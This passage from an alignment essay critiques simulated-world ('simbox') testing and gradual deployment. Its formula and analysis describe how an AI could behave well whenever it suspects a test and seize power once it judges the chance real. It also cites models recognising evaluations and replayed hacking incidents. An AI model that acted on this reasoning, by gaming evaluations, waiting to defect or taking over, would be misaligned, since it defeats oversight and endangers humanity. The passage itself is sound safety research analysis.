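Even moderate suspicion could invalidate the result. Let q be the probability an agent assigns to its chance of seizing power being real, G what it would gain if so, and L what it would lose if the chance were a test. A selfish agent that weighs these against each other seizes power only if

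q × G > (1 − q) × L, or equivalently q > L ÷ (G + L).

If G and L are equal, the threshold is 50%. An agent that puts q at 40% in every simulation and 60% in the real world would pass every test and then seize power. Continued doubt about whether its surroundings were real could restrain a selfish AI after its release, but only while q stayed below the threshold. A released AI could look for evidence that it was in the real world.

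A simulated opportunity to seize power may differ from a real one even if the agent fully believes it is real. Cannell's final test offers one clear choice with a certain outcome, whereas a real AI might gain influence through many small decisions, none of which looks like a takeover. The test would also measure how the agent treats others like itself, while a real AI would deal with the slower and perhaps weaker beings who created it.

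Cannell could answer that altruism should be a general habit, and that designers can vary the worlds until only agents with that general habit pass. Some worlds could include weaker creatures or let power accumulate slowly. Letting the other agents choose between the winners' worlds also helps, since they can judge everything a winner has done. But like domain randomisation, varying the worlds covers only the differences that the designers thought to include.

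Finally, an AI that knows only a fantasy world would have little practical use, since it could not cure a disease or write software. Cannell replies that the simbox tests a design, including its training methods, and that the final training run produces the useful system. A design that reliably learns to help whoever is around it should learn to help people when it is trained among them.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about usefulness, but it means that the system people finally use has never been tested in a simbox. The mathematical guarantees for simulation require the same system to act in both settings, so they don't cover this case. Cannell's argument also requires different training data to produce a very different mind, so that containment works, but to leave the mind's altruism intact, so that the final training run is safe. Both could be true if altruism comes from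 the design and ability from the data, but only the final run could show whether this holds in our world.

Developers could instead release the agent that passed and teach it about our world. They would be using the agent they had tested, but it would learn that its creators had deceived it throughout its life. They could rehearse this discovery by showing the agent a second, equally false world, although it might later suspect that our world was false too.

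### Language models already know too much

Current language models do not fit Cannell's proposal, because they learn about computers, simulations and methods for testing AI from human text before anyone can put them in a simulated world. Yudkowsky likewise notes that containment becomes much harder after an AI has trained on terabytes of internet text. Measurements of evaluation awareness show that some models recognise nearly all ordinary tests as tests.

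In 2022, Cannell thought that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, were unlikely to lead to human-level AI in their existing form. He expected brain-like agents that would learn mostly from experiences their developers could choose. Since then, the most capable systems have been built on models trained on enormous amounts of text, and a developer who gave up that text would probably fall far behind.

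Removing selected topics from the training text would preserve more of the model's ability, but the model could infer the missing topics from the remaining text. For example, a model trained only on books from before 1900 would know nothing about electronic computers, but it would still have read about divine judgement, stage plays and rulers who disguise themselves to test their subjects' loyalty.

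For models that already know our world, developers can try to make the test so similar to real use that this knowledge does not help the models tell the two apart. OpenAI does this by continuing real conversations, and Google by giving simulated sites their real addresses. Neither method provides a realistic opportunity to take over the world, because there is no record of one to copy. Even when Anthropic replicated its own, much smaller incidents, the models in harmful runs were never fully convinced that the situation was real.

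### Learning from smaller failures

If nobody can build a convincing test, developers might learn from real failures while they are still small. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended this possibility in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. Christiano agrees that powerful AI could irreversibly disempower humanity, that there may be no clear warning beforehand that everyone agrees on, and that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he rejects the claim that developers cannot learn much about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

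Christiano expects ordinary research methods to work on much of the alignment problem. Researchers can reproduce alignment failures at small scale and test whether a proposed method fixes them. He thinks the greater difficulty is institutional, because nothing forces a developer to solve alignment before building a more powerful system. He also expects early advanced AI to carry out large projects by combining skills learned on smaller tasks that give quick feedback. Developers would then have many chances to correct the AI's work, and could use the AI to speed up alignment research.

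This is the argument for gradual deployment. Developers release each system for work where they can tolerate its mistakes, study what goes wrong, and give the next system more responsibility only after correcting the faults. Real use exposes a system to situations its developers failed to imagine, as Andon Labs found when customers bargained with its AI shopkeeper. Anthropic's hacking incidents also revealed biased reasoning that its pre-release tests had not made clear.

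The same incidents show how this approach can fail. Two of the affected organisations did not notice the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic initially put too much of the blame on the faulty test set-up. Small failures help only if people notice them, explain them correctly and delay the next system until they have fixed the cause. Developers that delay may lose ground to competitors.

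Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher William MacAskill both argued, in a related objection, that the 2025 book's case relies on a sudden jump in AI capability. If capability rises gradually, developers can study many systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one.

Even if AI improves gradually, there is still a critical try, because one of the small steps takes AI from being unable to overpower humanity to being able to. But smaller steps make the systems before and after that point more alike, so most of what developers learned from the earlier system should apply to the later one. The exception is an AI that has been waiting for a chance to seize power. Its behaviour could change abruptly even if its abilities had barely improved, because an attempt would now succeed.

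The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether failures before the critical point resemble those after it. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* defends a position close to Yudkowsky's. It argues that studies of current models and the older theoretical arguments are about different subjects, so reassuring results from the studies do not refute the arguments.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose that a type of AI system has 20 possible faults, that developers fix every fault that appears before the critical point, and that each remaining fault has an independent 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If 90% of the faults appear early, two remain, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.7² = 49%. If only half appear early, ten remain, and the chance is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Even fixing a large share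 of the faults early may therefore not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Developers can collect some evidence on the question now. Before training a new model, they could predict which faults it will share with the previous one and which corrections will still work, then check. When Anthropic replayed its hacking incidents, one newer model usually declined to repeat an attack, but another almost never declined.

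A long series of correct predictions would support Christiano's view for most faults. It would be much weaker evidence about an AI that behaves well only until it can win, because none of the earlier systems would have had a chance to win. A simbox could safely offer that chance, but only to an AI that believed the chance was real.
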